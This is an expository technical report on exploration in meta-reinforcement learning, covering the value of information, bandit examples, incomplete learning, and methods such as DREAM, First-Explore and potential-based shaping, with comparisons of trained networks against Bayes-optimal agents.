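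Designers have tried to make the bonus track learning more closely. Random Network Distillation, introduced in 2018, gives a bonus for states whose features are hard to predict, regardless of how the agent got there. Lidayan and colleagues point out that this works for a television that switches among a few pictures, since they soon become familiar, but an endless supply of new pictures could still hold the agent's attention. Their version combines a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, which the agent loses when it leaves them, with a bonus for improving its predictions on a fixed set of transitions. The agent can't keep increasing either bonus by watching television. It found the real reward faster than it did without a bonus, and did not get stuck.

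Rewarding predictability has the opposite fault. Lidayan and colleagues cite work in which an agent rewarded for predicting its next observation could stay in front of a blank wall. Each of these bonuses is a proxy for the value of information, and helps only to the extent that it matches that value in the agent's environment.

### When inspecting the bush stops paying

Lidayan and colleagues note that the caterpillar should stay at the weed if γ is small enough, but they do not calculate the threshold. The break-even figures here and below are this report's own calculations from their rewards.

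Staying is worth 21/(1 − γ). Inspecting is worth

−5 + γ × [0.1 × 150/(1 − γ) + 0.9 × (−5γ + 21γ²/(1 − γ))]

Setting the two equal and multiplying through by 1 − γ gives

23.4γ³ − 4.5γ² + 20γ − 26 = 0

which has one real solution, γ ≈ 0.815. Above this the caterpillar should inspect the bush, and below it the caterpillar should stay. At γ = 0.95, a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 20, and at the break-even point it is worth only about 5.4. The caterpillar needs enough of a future to make up for the meals it misses on the trip.

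The same comparison gives the lowest probability of food that justifies a trip. At γ = 0.95, the caterpillar gains 2,425 if the bush has food and loses 69.4 if it does not. If p is the probability of food, inspection breaks even when

p × 2,425 = (1 − p) × 69.4

or p ≈ 0.028. A caterpillar that gives the bush a 3% chance should therefore go, although it will waste the trip 97 times in 100. At 2% it should stay, and it will never find out if the bush is full of food.

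### Giving up on the better option

The economist Michael Rothschild found a similar effect in 1974 in how a shop sets prices. The shop learns how customers respond to a price only by charging it, so each price is like the arm of a bandit. According to *Dynamic Pricing under Finite Space Demand Uncertainty* (2012), the optimal policy settles on one price after trying the others a limited number of times, and that price may not be the best. McLennan later showed that this can happen even when the shop can choose any price in a continuous range. David Easley and Nicholas Kiefer (1988) analyzed a more general class of control problems, in which the agent's beliefs eventually settle, but not always on the truth, an outcome economists call incomplete learning.

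The simplest example has one known arm and one unknown arm. *Two-Armed Restless Bandits with Imperfect Information* (2015) points out that the Gittins index reduces larger bandits to cases like this one.

Suppose that the known arm pays 0.6 on every pull. The unknown arm pays 1 with probability 0.75 if it is good and with probability 0.25 if it is bad, and the two are equally likely. With γ = 0.9, the known arm is worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6 if the agent never leaves it. The unknown arm has an expected reward of only 0.5 on the first pull, but the agent can drop it if it does badly. The agent then has to decide how many losses it will accept before returning to the known arm for good:

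| Rule for the unknown arm | Average return | Chance of abandoning it if it is good |
|---|---|---|
| Never try it | 6.000 | 100% |
| Stop when losses exceed wins by one | 6.245 | 33% |
| Stop when losses exceed wins by two | 6.148 | 11% |
| Stop when losses exceed wins by three | 5.985 | 4% |
| Never stop | 5.000 | 0% |

The best rule is to stop as soon as losses outnumber wins. If the first pull loses, the agent's belief that the arm is good falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and the agent never pulls that arm again. That decision is wrong about a quarter of the time. If an arm is good, an optimal agent eventually abandons it with probability one third. A more patient rule would make this mistake less often but would use too many pulls on bad arms.

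The mistake is permanent because the known arm gives no evidence about the unknown one. If the known arm's results gave evidence about the unknown arm, as in the two-task bandit, the agent would keep learning after switching.

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) give an example of an agent choosing between two actions. One always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives nothing until some unknown time and then gives 1 forever, or else never gives anything. The discount factor γ is 0.9 and the chance that the second action pays immediately is 0.25, so trying it on the first step is better than ignoring it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will never pay is at least 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.455, on a scale where the safe action is worth 0.5, so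 the agent should stop trying. If the second action begins to pay at step 101, the agent will keep getting 0.5 forever when it could be getting 1.

The pricing paper also gives an argument against accepting this. The optimal policy has the best average over all the markets a seller might face, but the seller faces only one. A seller who cares about that market may prefer a policy that is sure to find the best price eventually, even if it earns less on average. The average is more directly relevant to the meta-RL agent, which faces many tasks during training, but someone who uses the trained agent on a single task might have the same objection as the seller.

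### Agents that may never stop exploring

Cohen and colleagues studied what happens to agents that do have such a guarantee. They call an agent asymptotically optimal if, in every environment that a computer program could simulate, its expected return eventually approaches the best return available from its present position. The comparison is with what is possible from that position, so an agent that has fallen into a pit with no exit still counts as optimal if no other agent could do better from there.

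They prove that such an agent has to keep trying everything. Suppose it has pressed a button ten times and then stopped for good. One possible environment matches everything the agent has seen so far but gives maximum reward forever after the eleventh press. An agent that never presses again would fail in that environment, so it has to press an eleventh time. The same argument applies to the twelfth press and every later one, so the agent must press the button infinitely often as long as it keeps getting the opportunity.

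If each press has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 presses is below 0.7%, and its chance of surviving forever is zero. The agent can avoid this only if it loses access to everything that could destroy it. Cohen and colleagues regard that as incapacitation, because a real-world agent with no means of destroying itself would have lost most of its other abilities too. An asymptotically optimal agent therefore ends up destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1.

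The theorem assumes that the real environment does not offer nearly maximal rewards forever, since an agent that received them could stop exploring. A similar result holds for agents that only have to approach the best return on average over time. These agents include a version of posterior sampling that acts on each guess for longer and longer periods.

Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids this issue by assuming that the agent can reach every state from every other, so no mistake is permanent. Without this assumption, the guarantee is too strong to be desirable. However, the theorem describes only the limit and does not predict how soon an agent would come to harm. It also applies only to agents that must do well in every computable environment, including ones contrived to reward the eleventh press of a button. An agent that must do well only on a limited set of tasks need not explore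 forever.

A Bayes-optimal agent gives the magic button a small probability and eventually leaves it alone. AIXI, a theoretical Bayes-optimal agent that considers all computable environments, is not asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable given the alternative.

However, a Bayes-optimal agent isn't necessarily cautious. Suppose a bird may eat the caterpillar on its way to the bush, ending all its rewards. With the original 10% chance of food, the trip is worth making if the probability of being eaten is below about 30%. A caterpillar that dies loses only the reward it would otherwise have earned, and the chance of a full bush outweighs that loss. If a designer wants the agent to avoid such risks, the reward has to reflect how bad they are.

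Cohen and colleagues propose a different solution, an agent named Mentee that explores only by letting a mentor choose its actions. The more Mentee expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. They prove that it eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of handing over control goes to zero. In a simple environment with irreversible mistakes and a weak mentor, it outperformed both the mentor and existing asymptotically optimal agents. For the method to be safe, the mentor has to be trustworthy but not especially skilled.

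### Why a little information can be worth nothing

An agent may also decline to seek information because it can get too little of it. In 1984, Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed that, under certain conditions, the first small amount of information has no marginal value.

In the earlier example, the known arm has an expected reward of 0.6 and the unknown arm is equally likely to be good or bad. If the agent has only one pull left, it might first get a message about whether the unknown arm is good, and this message is correct with probability q. After a favorable message, the unknown arm has an expected reward of 0.25 + 0.5q, which exceeds 0.6 only if q is above 0.7. A message that is right 60% or even 70% of the time is worthless, since the agent would pull the known arm either way. Above q = 0.7, the message's value rises steadily, from 0.025 at q = 0.8 to 0.075 at q = 1.

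Now suppose the agent must pay 0.1 per unit of accuracy above q = 0.5. A perfect message costs 0.05 and is worth 0.075, so the agent should buy it. A message with q = 0.75 costs 0.025 but is worth only 0.0125. If the price rises above 0.15 per unit, the agent should buy nothing. A message of intermediate accuracy is not the best choice at any price.

Chade and Schlee (2001), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, list some consequences of the theorem: buyers do not want small quantities of information, their demand jumps as the price changes, and people tend to specialize in producing information.

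The theorem also covers agents that can adjust their actions gradually, such as a firm choosing a price. With no information, the firm sets the price with the highest expected profit. A weak signal makes it raise or lower that price slightly. Near the top of the profit curve, a slight change in price barely changes expected profit, so as the signal becomes weaker, the gain from responding to it shrinks faster than the amount of information does.

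The result can fail when its conditions are not met. If the agent is exactly undecided between two actions, even a weak signal can determine its choice, so a small amount of information has positive value at the margin. The two-task bandit starts in this position. Chade and Schlee also give the example of a signal that seldom appears but removes all doubt when it does. Its value can be positive however rare it is, because it always changes the agent's belief by a large amount when it appears. In *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information*, De Lara and Gilotte (2007) give a condition that depends only on the source of information and not on the agent's preferences. If a source meets this condition, a small amount of information from it has no marginal value to any agent. Otherwise, a small amount is valuable for at least one decision.

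Researchers also disagree about what counts as a small amount of information. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, measures information by how far it is expected to move the agent's belief, and assumes the agent gets the most useful kind for each amount. The first small amount then has a positive marginal value in any decision where information could matter. In the example above, the agent could replace a slightly accurate message with a 10% chance of a perfect one, which is worth 0.0075. If the agent instead gets the least useful kind, Whitmeyer finds that a small amount is almost always worthless.

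An agent with a hidden task usually can't choose the form its evidence takes. The caterpillar can walk to the bush and take a bite, but it learns nothing by walking only halfway. When the only available evidence is weak or takes several steps to obtain, it may be best to seek either none or a good deal of it. An agent that evaluates each step only by what that step reveals would miss the cases where seeking a good deal is best.

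### What makes more information worth seeking

Information is worth more to an agent that has longer to use it. If the caterpillar has a fixed number of steps and does not discount, it should inspect the bush when it has at least seven steps and stay at the weed when it has six. In the bandit with the known arm, the best rule at γ = 0.9 is to stop when losses exceed wins by one. Raising γ to 0.99 increases that margin to three and lowers the chance of abandoning a good arm from one in three to one in 27. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) points out that incomplete learning is a feature of discounted bandits, and that F. P. Kelly proved in 1981 that learning is complete when the index rule has no discounting.

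Higher stakes have a similar effect if they increase the difference between the tasks. With the original 10% chance of food and γ = 0.95, the caterpillar should inspect the bush only if a full bush gives a reward of more than about 55 per step, and 150 is well above that threshold. Multiplying every reward and cost by ten, however, would not change the decision.

Reducing the loss from a probe also helps, but the benefit depends on which part of the loss shrinks. The trip would remain worthwhile until the penalty for each move reached about 104, and the actual penalty is 5. Of the 69.4 that the caterpillar loses on a wasted trip, about 60 comes from missing three meals and less than 10 from the effort of moving. It would therefore gain more from a faster way to inspect the bush than from a less tiring walk.

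A probe can also be worthwhile because its result is used more than once. If the bush has only a 1% chance of food, a single caterpillar loses about 44 on average by inspecting it. Suppose its siblings keep eating on the same weed while it is away and learn the result after two steps. Each sibling gains 0.01 × 2,425 on average, which is about 22 after discounting for the wait. Three siblings together gain about 66, more than the first caterpillar loses, so the trip benefits the group. Similarly, a probe that lowers the reward in one episode of a trial can be worthwhile if later episodes use the result.

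## Why would training across many tasks produce this behaviour?

The outer loop of meta-RL only adjusts the network's weights to raise the average return across tasks. It does not apply Bayes' rule or solve an equation over hyperstates. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains why this can still produce a Bayes-optimal agent. The argument is about the best policy that training could find, and in practice training sometimes settles on a worse one.

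### From average return to a Bayes-optimal policy

Let p(M) be the probability that the training program draws task M, and let G be the return over a whole trial. The program looks for the policy π with the highest value of

J(π) = Σ p(M) × E[G | M, π]

where the sum runs over all the tasks. This sum is usually too large to calculate, so the program estimates it from the returns of N sampled trials:

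J(π) ≈ (G₁ + G₂ + … + G_N) / N

A Bayesian agent starts with a prior probability b(M) for each task. Its best policy is the one with the highest Σ b(M) × E[G | M, π], which is the same formula with b in place of p. The policy that does best on average in training is therefore Bayes-optimal for an agent whose prior is the task distribution.

The task M affects the return, but it is not an input to the policy, so one policy has to serve for every task. The policy can depend on the history h of what the agent has seen and done. Apart from the rewards already earned, the trials that begin with history h contribute to J(π)

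P(h) × Σ P(M | h) × E[return after h | M, π]

Nothing the agent does after h can change P(h), so the best continuation is the one with the highest average return under the posterior P(M | h).

The two-task bandit shows how the training data comes to reflect the posterior. Suppose the program draws 1,000 bandits, 500 of each task, and the agent begins each one by pulling arm 1. It wins in about 375 of the A bandits and 125 of the B bandits, so three quarters of the trials that begin with a win are task A, as Bayes' rule predicts. In those trials, pulling arm 1 again wins 62.5% of the time and switching to arm 2 wins 37.5%. Training therefore favors pulling arm 1 again after a win, although no part of the program calculates the probability of each task. Ortega and colleagues describe such samples as implicitly filtered by Bayes' rule.

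A different mix of tasks would produce a different agent. With equal numbers of each task, the agent should switch arms after losing on arm 1. If task A came up nine times in ten, the same loss would lower the probability of task A only to 0.75, and the agent should pull arm 1 again. Likewise, a caterpillar should learn to inspect the bush if 10% of bushes in training have food, but to stay on its weed if only 2% do, because the trip is worthwhile only above about 2.8%.

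Ortega and colleagues note that training an agent for the best average result ignores how widely its results vary, which makes the agent brittle if the training tasks are an imperfect copy of the real ones. They suggest changing the agent's attitude to risk by adjusting how often each task comes up in training according to how well the agent does on it.

Ortega and colleagues examined what a network trained in this way stores in its memory. They trained one with 20 memory cells to predict runs of ten tosses of coins with unknown biases. An ideal predictor needs only the numbers of heads and tails so far, much like Bellman and Kalaba's controller, so it should be in the same state after "heads, tails" as after "tails, heads". A plot of the network's internal states closely resembled the grid of counts that the theory predicts.

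### How a later payoff reaches an earlier probe

Lidayan and colleagues argue that standard algorithms ignore the value of information, but one of these algorithms can still train an agent that takes it into account. This is possible because the outer loop chooses among policies with memory. One such policy is "inspect the bush, then stay only if it has food", whereas the certainty-equivalent caterpillar compared only fixed rules. If learning raises the return, the outer loop can keep it like any other behavior. Hoppmann and Scholz describe the need to explore early as implicit in the goal of maximizing reward over several episodes.

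An experiment by Wang and colleagues shows how far the learned procedure can differ from the algorithm that trained it. In each round, the agent chose between two actions. Each led to its usual destination 75% of the time and to the other action's usual destination 25% of the time. One destination gave a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and the better destination varied between tasks. If an action led to its less usual destination and the agent got a reward there, a learner that repeats rewarded actions would choose the same action again, but one that uses a model of where each action usually leads would switch to the other action. The trained network switched, although its training algorithm had no such model. Wang and colleagues caution that this pattern has other possible interpretations.

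The training algorithm also has to credit a probe for the rewards that come later. A policy-gradient method, which both Duan's and Wang's groups used, makes an action more likely if the return after it is higher than expected and less likely if it is lower. In the eleven-armed bandit, the informative arm gives only 0.55 on average, compared with 1.4 for a random choice among the others, so training would discourage pulling it if only the immediate reward counted. With the discount factor of 0.8 that Wang and colleagues used, probing first and then using the result has an expected discounted return of about 12.4, compared with 6.8 for searching the other arms. Probing first would stop being the best choice if the discount factor were below about 0.22.

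Training must also change the weights so that the network's internal state after the probe still holds the clue on later pulls. To do this, the training program works backward from the later rewards through each intermediate state. In the eleven-armed bandit, Wang and colleagues carried this calculation through all five pulls.

Other algorithms pass credit back one step at a time. In the version Ortega and colleagues describe, the network estimates the value of an action from its reward plus the estimated value of the next action. The estimate for a probe can therefore rise only after the estimates for the later actions have risen. To allow time for this, their algorithm starts with nearly random actions and gradually favors those with the highest estimated values.

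### What the argument requires

The eleven-armed bandit can show what happens when one of the requirements is missing. These figures assume that training finds the best policy each setup allows:

| Training setup | What the agent learns to do | Average reward over five pulls |
|---|---|---|
| All requirements met | Pull the eleventh arm, then the good arm | 20.55 |
| No memory | Pull any of the first ten arms each time | 7 |
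| Only the next reward counts | Search the first ten arms | 11 |
| Agent copies experts who know the task | Search the first ten arms | 11 |
| A light marks the good arm | Follow the light | 25, while the light is there |

Without memory, the agent can't use the clue from the eleventh arm, so pulling that arm only loses reward. Limited memory causes less obvious problems. Ortega and colleagues point out that the number of histories a network must treat differently can grow exponentially with the length of the trial, unless many of them are equivalent, as they are for coin tosses.

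The design of the memory matters too. Wang and colleagues gave agents a choice between two unfamiliar pictures, one worth 1 and the other −1, for up to ten rounds with the same pair. The first choice had to be a guess, but its result identified the better picture for the remaining rounds. With the best training settings, 26% of runs with a single memory layer reached top performance, compared with 43% of runs with a stacked design.

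The task must also stay hidden during training. If a light always marked the good arm, the agent would have no reason to learn what the eleventh arm reveals, and it would do badly once the light was gone. Duan and colleagues add that the tasks must require different strategies, because otherwise the agent would gain nothing by telling them apart.

Information about the task can also enter training through a teacher. Ortega and colleagues show that training an agent to copy experts who know each task produces posterior sampling. After any history, the agent takes each action as often as the experts would across the tasks that are still possible. It never pulls the eleventh arm, because no expert would. Rewarding the agent for its own results avoids this problem.

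For training to reward a probe, the return has to include both the probe and the reward it leads to. When that reward comes in a later episode, a return that ends with the current episode gives the probe no credit. In *First-Explore, then Exploit*, Norman and Clune (2023) raise this concern about AdA, a DeepMind agent that adapts to complex new tasks. AdA's developers noted that it always maximized the return of the current episode. Norman and Clune suggest that AdA's success may depend on tasks where exploring does not require giving up reward, but they did not test this.

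The argument also does not cover trials longer than those in training. Duan and colleagues trained their maze agent with two episodes per maze, then tested it with five. Its successful paths in small mazes averaged 39.1 steps in the second episode and between 42.6 and 43.9 in the next three. It still found the target, but the extra episodes did not shorten its paths.

Finally, training has to find the best policy, which Ortega and colleagues call "a very strong assumption". *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes the same assumption when it claims that recurrent meta-RL copies the Bayes-optimal policy. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues found that meta-trained and Bayes-optimal agents behaved alike on a set of prediction and bandit tasks. They also showed that a Bayes-optimal agent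 is a fixed point of meta-learning, so further training would leave it unchanged, but this does not guarantee that training from a random starting point will reach that point.

Duan and colleagues found a case where the outer loop failed to find a better policy that the network was capable of. On bandits with 50 arms and 500 pulls, their network averaged a total reward of 438.9, compared with 463.7 for an approximation of the Gittins index. When they trained the same type of network to copy the Gittins strategy's choices, it performed as well as that strategy.

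Their other results suggest that this becomes harder as trials get longer. On small random tasks with ten states and five actions, the network scored 156.2 over ten episodes, compared with 150.2 for the best hand-designed method. Duan and colleagues think the network did well because it learned to start exploiting early when there was too little time to learn the whole task. Over 100 episodes, the best hand-designed method did better, scoring 1,973.9 compared with 1,913.7 for the network.

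Meta-learning can also happen when nobody intends it. Ortega and colleagues consider an agent that learns from one long stream of data. Because its memory is limited, some internal state must eventually recur, and the agent may be at a different point in the stream each time. Each stretch between recurrences then resembles a new hidden task that begins with the same memory. The designer can't easily control what the agent learns this way, and Ortega and colleagues describe this as an open problem in AI safety.

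### Why exploration can be hard to learn

An agent benefits from probing only if it can use what it finds, but it can practise using what it finds only by probing. *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) calls this a chicken-and-egg problem. In the paper's example, a robot cook gains nothing by finding ingredients until it can cook with them, and it can't learn to cook with them until it finds them.

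Norman and Clune argue that this can make training discourage exploration. The risk arises when exploring gives up immediate reward and is worthwhile only if the agent then uses the result reliably. Both conditions hold in the earlier choice between a known arm that gives a reward of 0.6 and an unknown arm. Trying the unknown arm helps only if the agent switches back in time when the results are poor. A network that has just started training has not yet learned when to do this, so each pull of the unknown arm earns it 0.5 on average instead of 0.6, and training makes these pulls less frequent. The network then gets less practice in responding to their results and may settle permanently on the known arm. An optimal agent can also settle on the known arm, but only after trying the unknown one.

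Why, then, did Wang and colleagues' network learn to pull the eleventh arm? A rough calculation suggests that the payoff was large enough for even clumsy use of the clue to be worthwhile. Suppose that after the probe the agent follows the clue on a fraction q of its pulls and otherwise picks at random from the first ten arms. Its average return is

0.55 + 4 × (1.4 + 3.6q)

This exceeds the 7 expected from five random picks once q is above about 0.06. If the agent has already learned to search the ten arms efficiently, which earns 11, q has to be above about 0.34. The training setup probably helped too, because Wang and colleagues gave the network a bonus for varied actions and gradually reduced it to zero. The network would therefore have kept pulling the eleventh arm for a while even if that arm looked bad.

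Norman and Clune built a harder case, a bandit whose first arm always gives a higher reward than the average arm but a lower one than the best arm. A recurrent agent like Duan's got an average reward of 56.1, compared with 123.3 for posterior sampling. A simple method could therefore solve the problem, so the agent's poor result came from its training. Norman and Clune report that longer training did not help.

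### Training exploration separately

Liu and colleagues propose a method called DREAM, which trains one policy to explore and another to exploit. During training, the program gives each task an identification number, which is not available later. DREAM uses it in three steps:

1. The exploitation policy receives a code z derived from the task's number and learns to earn reward with it. A penalty on the amount of information in z removes details that do not affect the reward, such as the color of the kitchen walls.
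2. The exploration policy learns to behave in a way that reveals z. Its reward does not depend on how well the other policy performs.
3. On a new task, a decoder estimates z from what the exploration policy observed, and the exploitation policy uses this estimate.

At each step, the exploration policy receives

log q(z | history after the step) − log q(z | history before the step) − c

where q is the decoder's probability for the code and c is a small penalty for taking time. Learning about irrelevant wallpaper earns nothing because z contains no information about it. An exploration policy can therefore learn to find the ingredients before the other policy can cook.

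Liu and colleagues compare DREAM with ordinary training in a simple bandit where one exploratory action reveals the task and the rest reveal nothing. In ordinary training, the agent at first receives little reward even after the revealing action, so it gives that action a low value and rarely takes it. If there are eight actions and the agent chooses at random 10% of the time, it takes the revealing action only about once in 80 episodes. They prove that DREAM needs fewer samples by a factor that grows at least in proportion to |A|^H × |M|, where |A| is the number of actions, H the number of steps and |M| the number of tasks. With eight actions, increasing H from one to three multiplies that expression by 64.

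Another test of DREAM used a grid world with four colored buses, whose destinations varied between tasks. In one version, touching a map revealed all the destinations. DREAM learned to read the map in the first episode and take the right bus in the second. Two methods that trained exploration and exploitation together ignored the map and the buses and walked to the goal, earning no more than an agent that did not explore. Posterior sampling also fell short, even assuming it had the correct posterior and the best policy for each task, because the best policy for a known task never includes reading a map.

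Liu and colleagues prove that the best solution to DREAM's separate goals gets as much reward in the exploitation episodes as an agent that is told which task it faces. The proof requires a long enough exploration episode, sufficiently flexible networks, and tasks in which no mistake is permanent. It also excludes rewards from the exploration episode, so DREAM may make a probe that a Bayes-optimal agent would skip because it loses more reward than its result later gains.

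Norman and Clune's method, First-Explore, does not need identification numbers and counts the reward from every episode. It trains two policies. The first learns to earn as much reward as possible in the current episode, and the second learns to produce episodes that help the first do better afterwards. After training, the program tests different values of k on new tasks, running the second policy for k episodes and then the first for the rest. It keeps the k that gives the highest total reward.

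On the bandit with the above-average first arm, First-Explore earned 127.7, more than twice the recurrent agent's 56.1. It earned 2.0 in a set of dark rooms with hidden treasures, where the recurrent agent earned 0.2, and 0.47 in a maze, where HyperX, the best of the other methods, earned 0.07. Early in training, HyperX rewards an agent for visiting new states, but this was evidently not enough to overcome the loss of reward from exploring. When Norman and Clune changed two of the three problems so that exploring no longer required giving up reward, the other methods improved significantly, which supports their explanation of the failure.

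First-Explore only approximates the Bayes-optimal policy. It fixes the number of exploration episodes, k, in advance, although the best time to stop exploring usually depends on what the agent has found. Its exploration policy is also trained without a penalty for reward lost within an episode, so that loss affects only the choice of k.

### Adding a bonus without changing the best policy

Another way to help training is to keep a single agent and add a temporary bonus. A Bayes-optimal agent doesn't need the bonus, but it may help the outer loop find such an agent. However, the policy that earns the most with the bonus may differ from the one that earns the most without it.

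Lidayan and colleagues tested this on Wang and colleagues' easy bandit, whose two arms give a reward with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. They trained networks from ten random starting points under each condition. The agent had ten pulls and saw its last choice, the result, and the number of pulls left. On average, a Bayes-optimal agent gets a total reward of about 8.4, compared with 9 for an agent that knows the better arm and 5 for one that chooses at random.

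Without a bonus, the networks at first tried both arms too often and gradually learned to explore less. Lidayan and colleagues interpret this as an initial overestimate of the value of information. Random behavior could also explain the early excess, since an agent that chooses at random will try both arms in 99.8% of bandits. Training did not reduce exploration too far, although it did in Norman and Clune's bandit. One likely reason for the difference is that gathering information does not conflict with earning reward in Lidayan and colleagues' task.

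The researchers then added a bonus equal to the number of times the agent had pulled whichever arm first gave it a reward. This made the agent exploit too much. If the worse arm gave the first reward, the agent could earn the largest total of reward and bonus by staying with that arm, whatever it gave afterward. For an agent that changes arms after every loss until its first win, the worse arm gives the first reward in about 6% of these bandits. The networks never reached the optimal result.

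The third version used the same count in a different way. Potential-based shaping, which Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999 for ordinary MDPs, rewards changes in a quantity φ called the potential. Lidayan and colleagues let φ depend on the whole history h, so it can reflect what the agent has learned as well as where it is. The bonus at step t is

F(h_t) = γφ(h_t) − φ(h_{t−1})

Here φ is the number of pulls of the first winning arm. With this bonus, the networks learned to exploit sooner than without one, and still reached the optimal strategy.

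The potential-based bonus leaves the best policy unchanged because the bonuses cancel over time. Adding them up over T steps, with the usual discounting, gives

γ^T φ(h_T) − φ(h_0)

All the intermediate potentials cancel. The starting potential φ(h_0) is the same for every policy. If φ is bounded and γ is below 1, the other remaining term shrinks to zero as T increases. In a task with a fixed end, that term is zero if the potential returns to zero when the task ends. For example, with γ = 1, an agent that pulls the first winning arm three times receives a bonus of 1 each time and loses 3 at the end. The bonus gives the agent earlier feedback without changing its total reward.

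Lidayan and colleagues prove that a bonus preserves the Bayes-optimal policy in every BAMDP if and only if it has this form. The cancellation shows that every bonus of this form preserves the policy. For the other direction, they show that any bonus of a different form changes the best action in some BAMDP, though it may still be harmless in a particular family of tasks. The theorem also assumes that only the training program receives the bonus, so the agent can't use it as evidence about its task.

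The guarantee covers only the best policy. Whether training finds that policy faster depends on whether the potential suits the tasks. When the arms give rewards with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the first arm to give a reward is usually the better one. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the worse arm would give the first reward in about 37% of bandits, so the same bonus would often encourage the wrong choice early in training.

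## How closely do trained networks match the Bayes-optimal agent?

Researchers can measure how far a trained network falls short of the Bayes-optimal agent only if the task is simple enough that they can calculate what that agent would do. In 2020, Mikulik and colleagues trained networks on fourteen such tasks, each lasting 20 steps, and compared the networks with the known optimal solutions. They examined how the networks behaved, how that behavior changed during training, and what the networks stored in memory.

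### Fourteen tasks with known solutions

Ten of the tasks required only prediction. At the start of each episode, the program drew a hidden setting, such as the bias of a coin, and the network had to predict the probability of each possible next result. Its predictions had no effect on what it saw next, so these tasks tested whether it could update a belief but not whether it could explore. The other four tasks were two-armed bandits, in which the network could learn about an arm only by pulling it.

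The correct prediction depends on which coins came up in training. For a coin, the Bayes-optimal predictor gives

P(heads next) = (α + heads so far) / (α + β + tosses so far)

where α and β describe the mix of coins. With α = β = 1, every bias is equally likely, and this is the formula from Bellman and Kalaba's example, which gives 4/6, or about 0.67, after three heads in four tosses. With α = 1 and β = 5, the coins land heads only one time in six on average, and the same four tosses give 4/10. Mikulik and colleagues used both mixes, so a network had to learn the right prior for each one as well as how to count.

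They trained ten LSTMs on each task, each starting from different random weights. An LSTM is a recurrent network with learned gates that control what it keeps in memory. The memory held 64 numbers in the prediction tasks and 512 in the bandit tasks.

To compare predictions, the researchers used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much worse a set of probabilities Q predicts results that really follow P:

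KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × log(P(x) / Q(x))

The sum runs over the possible results, and the divergence is zero only if P and Q agree. If the Bayes-optimal predictor gives heads a probability of 0.67 and the network gives it 0.60, the divergence is about 0.009. If the network gives it 0.40, as it would with the wrong prior from the example above, the divergence is about 0.145.

This measure doesn't suit bandits, because two arms can be equally good and an optimal agent may pull either one. For bandits, the researchers compared average reward over 500 episodes instead, so a network that chose different arms from the optimal agent but earned as much reward counted as a perfect match.

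By both measures, the trained networks were almost indistinguishable from the Bayes-optimal agents. The networks' behavior also generalized to episodes of 30 steps, although they had trained on episodes of only 20.

In the bandit tasks, however, the agent treated as optimal was only approximately optimal. Mikulik and colleagues used the Gittins index, which is optimal for a bandit with no fixed end, but their episodes stopped after 20 pulls. With their discount factor of 0.95, rewards after the twentieth pull would make up about 36% of the discounted total in an endless bandit. The index may therefore overvalue exploration near the end of an episode, and a network that had learned when episodes end could do slightly better. The small gap between the trained networks and the index agent suggests that this made little difference.

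The ten networks on each task behaved differently early in training but nearly the same by the end. They learned some parts of the episode before others. A Bayes-optimal agent is known from theory to be a fixed point of training, and these experiments show that networks can reach that point from random weights. In the bandit tasks, they reached it even though the training program traced the effects of memory back only five steps at a time.

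These tasks were small, though, and Duan and colleagues' network had performed worse than the Gittins strategy on larger bandits. Mikulik and colleagues acknowledge that in more complex tasks the network may be unable to represent the best policy, or training may fail to find it.

Another experiment tested networks that couldn't represent the best policy because they had no memory and saw only a window of the last few steps. Short windows made performance much worse. Extending the window to the whole episode restored nearly all of the lost performance in some tasks, but in others the improvement leveled off.

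### Comparing what the agents store

Two agents can behave alike for different reasons, so Mikulik and colleagues also compared the agents' internal states. They treated each agent as a state machine, which has a set of internal states, a rule that gives the output for each state and input, and a rule that gives the next state. For example, the state of the Bayes-optimal coin predictor is the number of heads and the number of tails so far.

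A machine M simulates a machine N if some function φ turns every state of N into a state of M, and two conditions hold:

1. If an input takes N from state s to state s′, the same input takes M from φ(s) to φ(s′).
2. For every input, N in state s gives the same output as M in state φ(s).

If each machine simulates the other, they perform the same computation.

Suppose a network's state records the order of the tosses as well as the counts. The Bayes-optimal predictor can simulate this network, because φ can map both "heads, tails, heads" and "tails, heads, heads" to the same state, two heads and one tail. But the network can't simulate the predictor, because φ would have to map that one state to two different ones. After 20 tosses, there are about a million possible orders but only 21 possible counts.

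Real networks have continuous states, so the researchers tested for approximate simulation. They reduced the network's memory to the two to four dimensions that the optimal agent needs, trained a second network to act as φ, and checked it on 500 new episodes. They first compared the states after translation, then tested whether the translated states produced the right outputs.

The Bayes-optimal agents simulated the trained networks well on both counts. When the networks simulated the Bayes-optimal agents, the outputs sometimes differed noticeably. Mikulik and colleagues think this is because the networks store more than they need, such as the order of the results, and nothing in training penalizes them for it. The method may also have contributed, because the researchers had to set all the discarded dimensions of a network's memory to their average values when they put a translated state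 into it.

Comparing states gives weaker evidence of a match than comparing outputs. In the bandits, untrained networks often did about as well as trained ones on the state comparison, because a large random network tends to give every history its own memory state, and φ can learn to compute the counts from those states. But an untrained network hasn't learned to use that information to produce its outputs.

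### A network with an explicit belief

The belief in an ordinary recurrent agent is mixed in with everything else in its memory. Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019), in *VariBAD*, introduced a design that separates the belief from the choice of action. It has three parts:

1. An encoder, which is a recurrent network, reads the history and produces a belief about a short list of numbers m that stands for the task. The belief consists of a mean and a variance for each number.
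2. A decoder uses m to predict the states and rewards of the whole trial, given the actions.
3. A policy receives the current state and the belief, and chooses an action.

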